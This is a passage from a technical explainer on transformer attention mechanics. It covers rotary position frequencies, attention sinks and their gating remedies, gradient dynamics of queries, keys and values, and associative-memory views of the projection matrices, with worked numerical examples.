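A real head also has fewer dimensions than there are features in the stream, so W_K must map some distinct features to similar keys. Luger and colleagues looked for such features in the head that selects multiple-choice answers. They passed its "correct answer" feature through W_K and checked which other features had similar keys.

The nearest features also marked content as relevant, though they were not specific to multiple-choice questions. These features were almost at right angles in the residual stream. The same pattern held for the head's queries. Another head links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". In that head, the features nearest to a year feature were all about years.

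Sharing directions can therefore be useful. The answer-selecting head seems to treat several kinds of "relevant" as equivalent, whereas the toy head of Lee and colleagues mixed unrelated codes because it lacked the room to keep them separate. Luger and colleagues examined only a few examples and are not fully convinced that the head has a single function.

Overloading the head in Franco, Loughridge and Crovella's small model made some features share directions, but most singular vectors still matched a feature. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides attention layers into pieces that usually span several heads, so a single head may also be the wrong unit for some behaviours.

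### How rotary frequencies separate position from content

In a head with rotary position encoding, the p-th pair of rotated entries contributes

|q_p| |k_p| cos(φ_p + ω_p (i − j)) / √d_k

to the score. Here |q_p| and |k_p| are the lengths of the two parts, φ_p is the angle between them before rotation, and ω_p is the pair's speed. The speeds are θ^(−2(p−1)/d_k), where θ is usually 10,000 in the original scheme. The fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian.

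The table shows the cosine for two parts that start out aligned.

| Distance in tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.995 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |

Moving a word by a few tokens can reverse a fast pair's contribution, so fast pairs are nearly useless for matching content. A slow pair's contribution stays almost the same over hundreds of tokens.

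Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found that in every layer of Gemma 7B, queries and keys were on average longest in the slowly rotating pairs, which the researchers think carry information about meaning. The product |q_p| |k_p| limits how much a pair can contribute, so the fast pairs usually had little influence. Values, which the encoding does not rotate, showed no such pattern. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were consistent with these findings.

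The exceptions were heads that attend by position, which relied on the fastest pairs. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, one such head attends to the current token and another to the previous one. A head can attend to the previous token by giving every position nearly the same key and using that key, rotated by one step, as its query. The query and key then align exactly at a distance of one token and quickly lose alignment at other distances. Barbero and colleagues prove that this can make attention as sharp as desired. A head that compares only content cannot do this, because repeated tokens would have identical keys.

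By the same reasoning, for any query and any distance, there is a key that gets its highest score under rotary encoding at exactly that distance. Random queries and keys have an average score of zero at every distance. Both results contradict the common explanation that rotary encoding makes attention fade with distance.

Some heads combine position and content. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the first token of the text. Its keys use fast pairs, which can pick out the previous position, and a band of slow pairs, which Barbero and colleagues believe keeps attention on the first token when there is no apostrophe.

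In a long enough text, even slow pairs turn too far for a head to attend reliably to a target based on its content. Barbero and colleagues prove this for a head with a single rotating pair. Increasing θ to 500,000, as in Llama 3, slows the rotation and postpones the problem.

They also trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models without rotation in the slowest quarter of pairs. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell from 4.463 to 4.441 on one dataset and from 6.443 to 6.442 on another. Removing all rotation raised it to 4.859 and 6.643. The improvement is tiny, but these models handled texts of only about 8,000 tokens, in which the slowest pairs turn by less than one radian.

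## What does a head do when no token is worth selecting?

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Lowering all the scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, so the head still adds a weighted average of values to the residual stream even if no earlier token is relevant.

When no token is worth selecting, trained heads usually attend to a position whose value is close to zero. Researchers call such a position an attention sink, and it is usually the first token of the text. Suppose three ordinary tokens have the values (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), while the first token has the value (0, 0) and a score of 5.

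| Situation | Weight on the sink | Mixed value |
|---|---|---|
| No sink, all three tokens score 0 | | (2, 2) |
| Sink scores 5, the others score 0 | 0.980 | (0.040, 0.040) |
| Sink scores 5, the token with value (3, 0) scores 8, the others score 0 | 0.047 | (2.857, 0.002) |

The same head can therefore output almost nothing at one position and pass on a token's value at another. If the sink's value is exactly zero, the mixed value equals the weighted average of the other tokens' values multiplied by 1 minus the sink's weight. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes this factor as an implicit gate.

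A sink, like any other position, gets less attention weight as the text grows. If the sink scores 5 and the 3,999 other tokens each score 0, the sink gets only about 4% of the attention.

A head could also produce a small output by averaging values that cancel out, but a strong sink leaves little room for this. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a limit on the length of the sink's value v_s. If the sink gets at least 1−ε of the attention, the output has length at most δ, and no value is longer than V, then

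‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If a sink receives 98% of the attention, the head's output is exactly zero, and no other token's value is longer than (3, 3), then the sink's value can have a length of at most 0.09.

Real sinks also use a little cancellation. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that sinks' short value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens. If the other tokens average 2 in some direction and the sink has −0.2, the output in that direction is zero when the sink's weight is 0.91, and it grows in magnitude again as the weight increases further. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds this pattern in trained models, where the output is smallest at sink weights well below 1.

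### How researchers found sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) describe coming across the problem in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to make models generate text of unlimited length. To save memory, they kept only the keys and values of the most recent tokens. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when they kept the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

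The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60. Xiao and colleagues concluded that heads put unneeded attention on the first tokens because every later position can see them. Deleting these tokens removes a large part of the softmax denominator, so the remaining tokens get much more weight than they did in training.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that other researchers had described similar patterns since 2019 under names such as "null attention". They also measured how common sinks are in Llama 3.1. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 46% of heads gave the marker that opens the text at least 80% of their attention on average. The figure was 73% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 78% for the 405-billion-parameter model.

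### How sinks form during training

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained many small models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token got more than 30% of its attention on average. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 training steps, and 18% of heads had one by the end. Sinks did not form in models trained on much less data.

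The sink doesn't have to be the first token. When Gu and colleagues put random tokens in the first two positions of every training text, most sinks moved to the second position. When they always put the same token in the second or third position, the sink moved to that position.

They then gave each head an extra key that was not attached to any token, with a value fixed at zero. Sinks formed on this key in 73% of heads and on the first token in none, and the loss barely changed (3.72 instead of 3.73). When they instead fixed the extra value at a large size, the sinks moved back to the first token. This is strong evidence that heads use a sink because its value is small.

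In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) explain how high scores and small values develop together. They trained a model with one head and one MLP on sequences of characters. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character repeated the one that came just before that "t", "e" or space. After any other character, the next one followed the statistics of character pairs in Shakespeare. The MLP learned the pairs and the head learned the copying. When there was nothing to copy, the head attended to the start of the sequence, which had the smallest value.

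When no token is worth selecting, the MLP already predicts well, and adding an ordinary token's value makes the prediction worse. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of the position whose value does the least harm. That value then affects more predictions, so training further reduces its effect, which makes the position an even better sink. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement.

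They analysed each half of the process in a simplified model. When the value is held small and constant, the sink's score grows like half the logarithm of training time, so training for 100 times as long adds about 2.3 to the score. When the score is held high, the value shrinks toward a vector that adds the same small amount to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the theory, training can also settle without a strong sink, so the theory does not fully explain why the trained models end up with one.

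Guo and colleagues found similar behaviour in full-size models. Head 16.25 of Llama-2-7B is active on computer code but dormant on Wikipedia text, where it attends to the first token. Setting its output to zero clearly raised the loss on code and had little effect on Wikipedia. In saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B, the sinks' value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000, while the gap between their attention scores and those of other tokens grew. The OLMo measurements came mostly from one layer and one short prompt.

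To become a sink, the first token needs a key that queries match regardless of the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how models produce one. In Llama-2-7B, the second layer's MLP writes a few enormous numbers into the first token's residual stream, and a late MLP cancels them. In the layers between, normalisation makes all the other entries tiny, so attention layers receive almost the same vector for the first token in every text. When Sun and colleagues removed the enormous numbers by changing the normalisation, the sinks remained.

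### Adding a term to the softmax

A model does not need a sink token if its heads can give out less than 100% of their attention. The gpt-oss models allow this by adding a learned number b for each head to the softmax denominator:

α_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards b's share and does not scale the remaining weights back up. With b = 5, the three ordinary tokens in the earlier example give the same mixed values as before, even though the sink token is gone. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash as another model with this term.

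*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the extra term has the same effect as multiplying every ordinary attention weight by

σ(log Σ_m exp(s_im) − b),  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

The multiplier is close to 0 when all the scores are well below b and close to 1 when at least one score is well above b. The overall level of the scores now matters, as well as their differences.

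The extra term doesn't always replace the first token as the sink. Xiao and colleagues tested a version with b fixed at 0 in a 160-million-parameter model, and the model still relied on several initial tokens. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that the learned version in gpt-oss effectively removes sinks from real tokens. But *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that with a similar term, the first token remained the main sink in several heads. The term brought no clear improvement in perplexity, and the final design omits it.

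Any improvement in loss from the learned term is small. In *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the term lowered the loss by 0.019 in models with 10 million parameters and by 0.005 to 0.010 in models with 50 to 350 million. At the largest size, the uncertainty was almost as large as the improvement.

### Gating the output

Another solution is to let a head shrink its mixed value after computing it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute a gate from the residual stream at the current position and multiply the mixed value by it, entry by entry:

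g_i ← g_i ⊙ σ(W_G x_i)

W_G is a learned matrix, and each entry of the gate lies between 0 and 1. When these entries are near 0, the head writes almost nothing, even if it attends to ordinary tokens. The gate is applied between W_V and W_O, so no single fixed W_OV describes what the head writes at every position.

Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in models with 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active for any token.

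| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each entry of the mixed value | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Gate on the values before mixing | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gate that is the same for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Gate for each entry that cannot go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The attention sinks almost disappear only when a head can close its gate at some positions and open it at others. A gate on a token's value affects every later position that attends to the token, so it can't turn the head off at just one of them. A gate that stays above 0.5 can't turn the head off at all, and the model with this gate has nearly as much attention on the first token as the model without a gate.

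Abstention explains only part of the drop in perplexity. The gate that stays above 0.5 gives almost half of the improvement while leaving the sinks in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinear function, which lets the head compute more than W_V and W_O can together. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* also finds a separate benefit, with the better of two gates lowering the loss by a further 0.004 to 0.009 in models that already had the extra softmax term.

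Gating also helped when Qiu and colleagues took smaller models trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens and extended them to handle 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a test of long-text tasks and the ungated one scored 31.7, though their scores at 32,000 tokens had been nearly equal before the extension. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly when the position encoding changes, but they have no rigorous explanation.

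### Do sinks exist to prevent over-mixing?

A sink can let one head do nothing, but Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also serve the model as a whole by limiting how much information spreads between positions. After many layers of averaging, the vectors at different positions can become too similar. Attention to a sink reduces the weights between ordinary tokens, so a change at one position has less effect on the others.

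To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model when they removed the text's opening marker, which serves as the sink. This test doesn't isolate mixing very well, because removing the marker can also break the model. In a small model that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always in first position, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

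If their account is right, models trained on longer texts should also have more sinks. They trained models with about 120 million parameters on the same number of tokens but different text lengths. Sinks were almost absent with texts of 128 tokens and much more common with longer ones, although the models reached similar losses. This supports their account, but longer texts also contain more irrelevant tokens, which makes abstaining useful more often.

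The prediction that larger models have more sinks has mixed support. It holds for the three Llama 3.1 models, but among the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia showed this trend.

Sinks can also form where over-mixing across layers is impossible. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considers a single head that must output the average of the preceding tokens at one trigger position and zero everywhere else. If the head gave ordinary tokens much weight at the other positions, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero. But the head uses those same values to compute the average at the trigger, so it must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every other position.

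Ran-Milo also proves that a head can solve the task without a sink if it replaces the softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Experiments with one and two layers agreed with both results. In real models with 1 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues nearly eliminated sinks by using weights that need not sum to 1, and the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10.

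The need to abstain is therefore enough to produce sinks, at least in simple tasks. Abstaining may be useful in deep models partly because it prevents over-mixing, and Barbero and colleagues themselves describe sinks as a way for heads to do approximately nothing. The success of gated models doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a closed gate both lets a head abstain and stops it from mixing information.

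### Sinks that pass something on

Some sinks have values of ordinary size, so heads that attend to them do not abstain. Fesser and colleagues found both these sinks and sinks with small values in models that process images. Setting the small values to zero changed little, but replacing them with ordinary values disrupted the model's representations. Setting the ordinary-sized values to zero had a large effect, because heads were using them to add nearly the same vector at many positions.

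Gating removed the first kind of sink from one image model but increased the second kind from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The total number of sinks is therefore a poor measure of how much a model abstains.

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that process images and text. In models whose layers can all attend to the start of the text, sinks within the image took 29–77% of the attention given to the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output's length. In the layers of Gemma 4 that can attend only to nearby positions, and so cannot reach the sink at the start, the image sinks had values of ordinary size and supplied most of the output.

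## How does the training error change queries, keys and values?

Sinks form because attention scores and values change together during training. Both respond to the same error at the output, and the chain rule gives the exact change in each. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives these changes for a single head whose output goes straight to the logits.

### The gradient for values

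For the cross-entropy loss, the derivative with respect to a token's logit is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token was correct. Let p_i be the list of probabilities at position i, and y_i a list with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. W_O maps the mixed value directly to logits in this model, so

u_i = ∂L/∂g_i = W_O^T (p_i − y_i)

The vector u_i is the upstream gradient, so moving the mixed value g_i slightly in the direction −u_i lowers the loss. In a deep transformer, u_i also includes the effects of g_i on every later layer, and training software computes it by working backwards from the output. The formulas below do not depend on where u_i comes from. Oursland notes in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) that they hold for any loss and any softmax module.

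Since g_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j, a change in v_j reaches g_i scaled by α_ij. Adding this up over all the positions that can attend to j gives

∂L/∂v_j = Σ_i α_ij u_i

Gradient descent multiplies this by a learning rate η and subtracts it from v_j, so a value responds most to the queries that attend to it most. The step changes the loss at position i by roughly

−η α_ij Σ_r α_rj (u_i · u_r)

When queries have errors that point in similar directions, a value update that reduces one query's error also reduces the others'. If two queries attend equally to position j and have exactly opposite errors, their contributions to the update of that position's value cancel and the value does not change, so only a change in attention can reduce both errors.

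### The gradient for scores

The derivative of the loss with respect to an attention weight is b_ij = u_i · v_j. If b_ij is positive, more weight on position j would raise the loss. But the weights sum to 1, so a head can't raise one without lowering others. The derivative of the softmax accounts for this:

∂α_ij/∂s_ik = α_ij (δ_jk − α_ik)

where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Combining the two derivatives gives

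∂L/∂s_ij = α_ij (b_ij − Σ_k α_ik b_ik)

The sum is the attention-weighted average of b over all positions. Gradient descent raises the score of every position whose b is below this average and lowers the score of every one above it. For any one query, the score gradients add up to zero.

The average also equals u_i · g_i, because g_i is the weighted average of the values. The score gradient is therefore α_ij u_i · (v_j − g_i). Raising a score pulls g_i toward v_j, and the dot product measures whether that pull raises or lowers the loss. *FlashAttention-2* (2023), a fast method for computing attention on graphics processors, computes this average as u_i · g_i, once for each position. *FlashBoB* (2026) differentiates the same score gradient again.

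In *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, Litman (2025) had already proved that this gradient is identical to an advantage-based policy gradient from reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. Such a gradient makes an action more likely if its reward is above average. Here the action is attending to position j, and the reward is −b_ij. A program that learns by trial and error has to sample actions to estimate their rewards, whereas b_ij is computed exactly for every position at once.

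### The three-token example, continued

In the earlier example, the query at the third position gave the three positions weights of 0.673, 0.164 and 0.164. Suppose the model has two output tokens, W_O is the identity matrix and the second token is correct. The two logits are then the mixed value, (0.673, 0.164). The model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, so the loss is 0.980 and u is (0.625, −0.625). The average b is 0.318.

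| Position | Weight | Value | b | Score gradient | Value gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | (1, 0) | 0.625 | +0.206 | (0.420, −0.420) |
| 2 | 0.164 | (0, 1) | −0.625 | −0.154 | (0.102, −0.102) |
| 3 | 0.164 | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.052 | (0.102, −0.102) |

Gradient descent subtracts these numbers, so position 1 loses attention and the other two gain it. Position 2 gains the most because its value supports the correct token. Position 3 has a value of zero, which supports neither token, and its score rises only because zero does less harm than the current average.

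The value at position 1, which received too much attention, moves toward the correct token about four times as fast as the other two values. Training can thus correct the same error either by shifting the head's attention to other positions or by changing the value at the position it already attends to.

The next table treats the scores and values as free numbers and takes one step with η = 1.

| What the step updates | Loss afterwards |
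|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.980 |
| Scores only | 0.908 |
| Values only | 0.633 |
| Scores and values | 0.600 |

Updating both lowers the loss by 0.380, less than the 0.418 total from the two separate updates, because the value update also removes much of the reason to attend elsewhere. It reduces the score gradient at position 1 from 0.206 to 0.089.

### Queries, keys and the shared matrices

Each score is a dot product divided by √d_k, so the score gradients carry over to queries and keys:

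∂L/∂q_i = Σ_j (∂L/∂s_ij) k_j / √d_k

∂L/∂k_j = Σ_i (∂L/∂s_ij) q_i / √d_k

A query moves toward the keys of positions that do better than average and away from the other keys. In the example, the query (2, 0) has gradient (0.146, −0.109), so a small step against the gradient turns it away from key 1 and toward key 2. The keys move parallel to the query. Key 2 starts at right angles to the query and has gradient (−0.218, 0), so a step against that gradient tilts it toward the query.

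Because the score gradients sum to zero, a query's gradient depends only on the differences between keys. Adding the same vector to every key would not change that gradient.

Queries, keys and values are not parameters, however. The model computes them afresh for every text, and training changes only the matrices that produce them:

∂L/∂W_Q = Σ_i (∂L/∂q_i) x_i^T

∂L/∂W_K = Σ_j (∂L/∂k_j) x_j^T

∂L/∂W_V = Σ_j (Σ_i α_ij u_i) x_j^T

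Each term is an outer product, a matrix that links one change in the output to one input vector. The sums run over every position in every text of a training batch and together determine which directions the matrices learn. In grouped-query attention, a shared W_K or W_V also receives gradients from all the heads in its group.

Because all positions share these matrices, an update for one token changes the others too. A step on W_V changes the value at position m by

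−η Σ_j (x_j · x_m) ∂L/∂v_j

Suppose the three stream vectors in the example have length 1, the first two have a dot product of 0.8, and the third is at right angles to both. The value at position 2 moves by −0.702 η u. If each value could be adjusted independently, it would move by only −0.164 η u. Most of the change comes from the error at position 1, because the stream vectors at positions 1 and 2 are similar.

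The same coupling applies to keys. A position that no query attends to can still get a new key because the head learned something about a similar token elsewhere. The change may help or hurt at that position, and any correction has to come from other training examples.

### The feedback loop between routing and values

The score and value gradients reinforce each other. If v_j is more helpful to query i than the average value, the score s_ij rises. The larger weight gives u_i more influence over v_j, so v_j moves further in the direction that helps query i. This makes v_j more helpful, and the score rises again. Agarwal and colleagues use this loop to explain how values come to serve particular groups of queries. The same loop produces attention sinks when the most helpful value is the one that adds least to the output.

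Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, prove where the loop leads in a simplified model. They train a set of scores a_j and values v_j directly, with no queries or keys, to classify one example correctly. Let m_j measure how strongly v_j supports the correct class, as its dot product with a fixed target vector β. In the limit of very small steps, the two quantities change at the rates

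dm_j/dt = γ ‖β‖² α_j

da_j/dt = γ α_j (m_j − Σ_k α_k m_k)

Here γ is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong class. If attention starts out uniform and the m_j all differ, the position with the largest m_j continues to have the largest throughout training, so a tiny random advantage at the start determines which position the model selects. The gaps between the m_j grow, that position's attention weight approaches 1, and the loss approaches zero. Many solutions with spread-out attention would also classify the example correctly, but training doesn't end at any of them.

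In the three-token example, attention starts out uneven, with the most weight on the wrong token. The table shows continued training on that text with η = 1, which updates scores and values together. A value's "lead" is its second entry minus its first, so a positive lead supports the correct token.

| Steps | Weight on position 1 | Weight on position 2 | Lead of value 1 | Lead of value 2 | Loss |
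|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.164 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.210 | −0.16 | 1.20 | 0.600 |
| 7 | 0.529 | 0.294 | 1.75 | 2.05 | 0.171 |
| 13 | 0.542 | 0.305 | 2.54 | 2.50 | 0.095 |

At first, the head attends most to position 1, whose value does not support the correct token, although the value at position 2 does. Attention moves away from position 1 for seven steps and then starts to return. Training also changes the value at position 1, and by step 13 it supports the correct token more strongly than the value at position 2 does.

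A real head has less freedom to do this because it computes its values with the same W_V in every text. In other texts, the token at position 1 may need to support the first output. Training on those texts pushes its value back, so changes to the scores have to correct more of the error. The outcome depends on the whole dataset and on how fast the values change relative to the scores.

Small trained models show a similar exchange between heads. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) reports that heads first compete for the most useful attention pattern, then specialise one at a time. The heads that have not yet specialised compensate through their value matrices. Freezing the values to study attention alone would hide this compensation.

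### When the error hardly reaches the scores

The score gradient contains the factor α_ij, so a position with almost no attention gets almost no gradient through its own score. If the correct token has a weight of 0.001, its score gradient is a thousandth of the difference between its b and the average. The value gradient contains the same factor.

A related problem arises when a head puts nearly all its attention on one wrong token. The average b is then almost equal to that token's own b, which makes the score gradient very small, so nearly all the correction goes into the value. With the query (10, 0) instead of (2, 0), position 1 in the example has a weight of 0.998. The loss rises to 1.311, but the score gradient at position 1 drops from 0.206 to 0.0019, while the value gradient there grows from 0.420 to 0.729 in each entry.

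Duvvuri and Dhillon (2024), in *LASER*, measured attention weights while training a language model with 2.2 billion parameters. About 80% were below 0.001 and about 20% below one ten-millionth. The first figure is not necessarily a problem, because the average weight among a thousand tokens is 0.001 and most of those tokens probably deserve no attention. The measurement does not show how many of the small weights were on useful tokens.

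One proposed method averages the exponentials of the values and takes the logarithm of the result. With two positions, where α is the attention weight on the first, the ordinary score gradient contains the factor α(1 − α), which is small when α is near 0 or 1. With this method, if the first position has a much larger value than the second, the factor for the first is roughly 1 − α, so it no longer vanishes when α is small. In language models with 234 million to 7.7 billion parameters, the method lowered test loss by up to 1.7%. It also alters what a head can compute, so larger gradients may not account for the whole improvement.

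Score gradients can also be near zero when the head's choice of position makes no difference. If a text mentions John twice and both mentions have the same value, moving attention from one to the other leaves the mixed value unchanged. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves a version of this for the gradient of an output logit. The score gradient can be tiny even when the logit depends strongly on the attention weights, so a small score gradient does not mean that a head is unimportant.

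Learning can stall when the right positions are hard to find. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained models on a task in which a fixed sparse matrix determines which input positions each output depends on. With 512 inputs, an ordinary model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Adding a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions made learning begin immediately. This fits the formulas, since the bonus supplies the attention weight that both gradients depend on. But weak gradients may not have been the only obstacle, because the bonus also gives the model the correct positions, which it would otherwise have to discover.

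### The comparison with expectation–maximisation

Agarwal and colleagues compare these dynamics to expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical algorithm for sorting data into clusters without labels. The E-step gives each cluster a share of the responsibility for each data point, according to how well the cluster explains the point. The M-step then moves each cluster's centre to the average of the data points, weighted by those shares. The algorithm repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

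In the comparison with expectation-maximization, attention weights are the responsibilities and value vectors are the cluster centres. The value gradient Σ_i α_ij u_i resembles an M-step because each query contributes to a value's update in proportion to its attention weight on that value. The score gradient resembles the E-step because it shifts responsibility toward the values that help most. Once all the b_ij for a query are equal, its scores stop changing, but it continues to update the values as long as u_i isn't zero. Agarwal and colleagues think this is why attention patterns often settle while values are still improving.

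The paper presents the comparison with EM as an interpretive framework rather than a derivation. Ordinary EM never worsens the fit to the data from one round to the next, but the paper derives no such guarantee for attention. Cluster centres in EM move toward observed data, whereas values move in response to errors from the rest of the network. Attention weights also differ from EM's responsibilities because the head computes them from queries and keys, before the loss compares the prediction with the correct token.

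Oursland describes a case in which gradient descent does use EM's responsibilities. The model assigns each data point a distance d_j from each cluster j, and the training objective is log Σ_j exp(−d_j). The derivative with respect to d_j is then exactly −r_j, where r_j is the cluster's responsibility for the point. But an attention head's softmax is inside the network and the loss is computed later, so the derivative with respect to a score is the difference from the average derived above, rather than −α_ij. Attention also has no lasting set of centres, because each text produces new value vectors and only W_V persists.

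The experiments add little support. In the first, Agarwal and colleagues trained one head on five random input vectors with random labels from three classes. Over about 100 steps, attention concentrated on a few positions and the loss fell smoothly. They also report that the values moved within a low-dimensional subspace, but each value had only two entries, so any movement would have been low-dimensional.

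The second experiment used sequences of 2,000 symbols from an alphabet of eight. Each symbol repeated the previous one with probability 0.3 and otherwise changed, more often to a nearby symbol than a distant one. The head received a noisy vector for the previous symbol and had to predict the current one. One version used a learning rate of 0.01 for all parameters, and the "EM-like" version raised it to 0.1 for the value parameters. The results are averages over five runs of 1,000 steps.

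| | Same rate for all | Faster values |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | 2.058 | 1.970 |
| Accuracy | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| Steps to reach a loss of 2.058 | 1,000 | 430 |

Guessing uniformly among eight symbols gives a loss of 2.079, and the lowest possible loss without noise is 1.829. The version with a faster learning rate for values achieved about 44% of that possible reduction, and the version with a single rate achieved about 9%. The single-rate version had barely started to learn, although Agarwal and colleagues describe both as approaching the theoretical minimum.

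Both versions compute all the gradients together and apply them at the same time, rather than alternating between an E-step and an M-step, so the experiment compares two settings of gradient descent. A higher learning rate for all the parameters might have produced the same speedup, but the experiment didn't test this. The result shows that faster value updates helped in this setup, but not that the EM analogy explains why.

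Both experiments used one head in one layer, without a residual connection or normalisation. The analysis also assumes small, plain gradient steps, whereas optimisers for large models usually rescale each parameter's update. Agarwal and colleagues suggest recording each b_ij and its difference from the average while training a full-size model, to predict where attention will grow, but they have not yet done this.

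## Which directions do the projection matrices learn?

With plain gradient descent, a trained matrix equals its random starting value plus a sum of the outer products in the gradient formulas. The directions a head learns therefore depend on which vectors occurred together and how much each pairing affected the loss.

### Every update links two vectors

The links are easiest to see if we treat W_OV and W_QK as single matrices. Let r_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to what the head writes at position i. Then

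∂L/∂W_OV = Σ_i Σ_j α_ij r_i x_j^T

∂L/∂W_QK = Σ_i Σ_j (∂L/∂s_ij) x_i x_j^T / √d_k

In a one-layer model without normalisation, −r_i is the unembedding direction of the correct token minus the average of all unembedding directions, weighted by the model's probabilities. A step against the first gradient therefore links each attended token to the token that came next. If a head attends to "Israel" and the next token is "nes", W_OV changes so that attention to "Israel" raises the logit of "nes" a little more in every text.

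W_QK links the vector x_i at the query position to the vector x_j at the key position. If the value at position j reduces the loss more than the average value does, a gradient step adds a positive multiple of x_i x_j^T to W_QK. Afterwards, any position whose vector resembles x_i gives a higher score to any position whose vector resembles x_j.

*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to explain why W_QK differs between two kinds of model. Models that fill in missing words attend in both directions, so a pair of tokens contributes x_i x_j^T and x_j x_i^T in similar amounts, and W_QK becomes roughly symmetric. Models that predict the next token use only the current and earlier positions as keys. The paper proves that a few columns of W_QK then tend to grow much larger than the rest, so a few entries of the key-side stream vector have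 an outsized effect on the score. Both patterns appeared in many families of open models. Rotating the residual stream would preserve the symmetry but could spread out the large columns, so the columns are weaker evidence than the symmetry about what a head computes.

Real heads train W_Q and W_K separately. If G is the gradient for W_QK, a small step on both matrices changes their product by roughly

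−η (G W_K^T W_K + W_Q^T W_Q G)

This is still a sum of outer products, but one vector in each product is now multiplied by the existing matrices. A head therefore learns fastest about directions it already reads. If W_Q and W_K were both zero, neither could change.

### Retrieval and interference

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe such matrices as associative memories. Suppose a matrix stores pairs (a_m, b_m) with strengths c_m:

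W = Σ_m c_m b_m a_m^T

Multiplying it by one of the stored inputs gives

W a_n = Σ_m c_m (a_m · a_n) b_m

If the inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, only c_n b_n remains, so the matrix returns exactly the partner of a_n. Otherwise the result also contains some of the other partners, which is called interference.

For example, suppose W_OV has stored "Paris" with "France" and "Rome" with "Italy", each with strength 1, but has not stored "Milan". The unembedding directions of the two countries are at right angles, but the vectors for the two stored cities have a dot product of 0.6.

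| Attended token | Stream vector | Added to "France" | Added to "Italy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rome | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Milan | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.8 |

Rome's overlap with Paris weakens the answers for both cities, but its overlap with Milan produces a sensible answer for Milan, which the matrix was not trained on. Further training can completely separate the answers for Paris and Rome by pairing "France" with (1, −0.75) and "Italy" with (0, 1.25). Both vectors are mixtures of the Paris and Rome vectors, so the same kind of update can produce them. Attention to Milan would then add −0.75 to "France" and 1.25 to "Italy".

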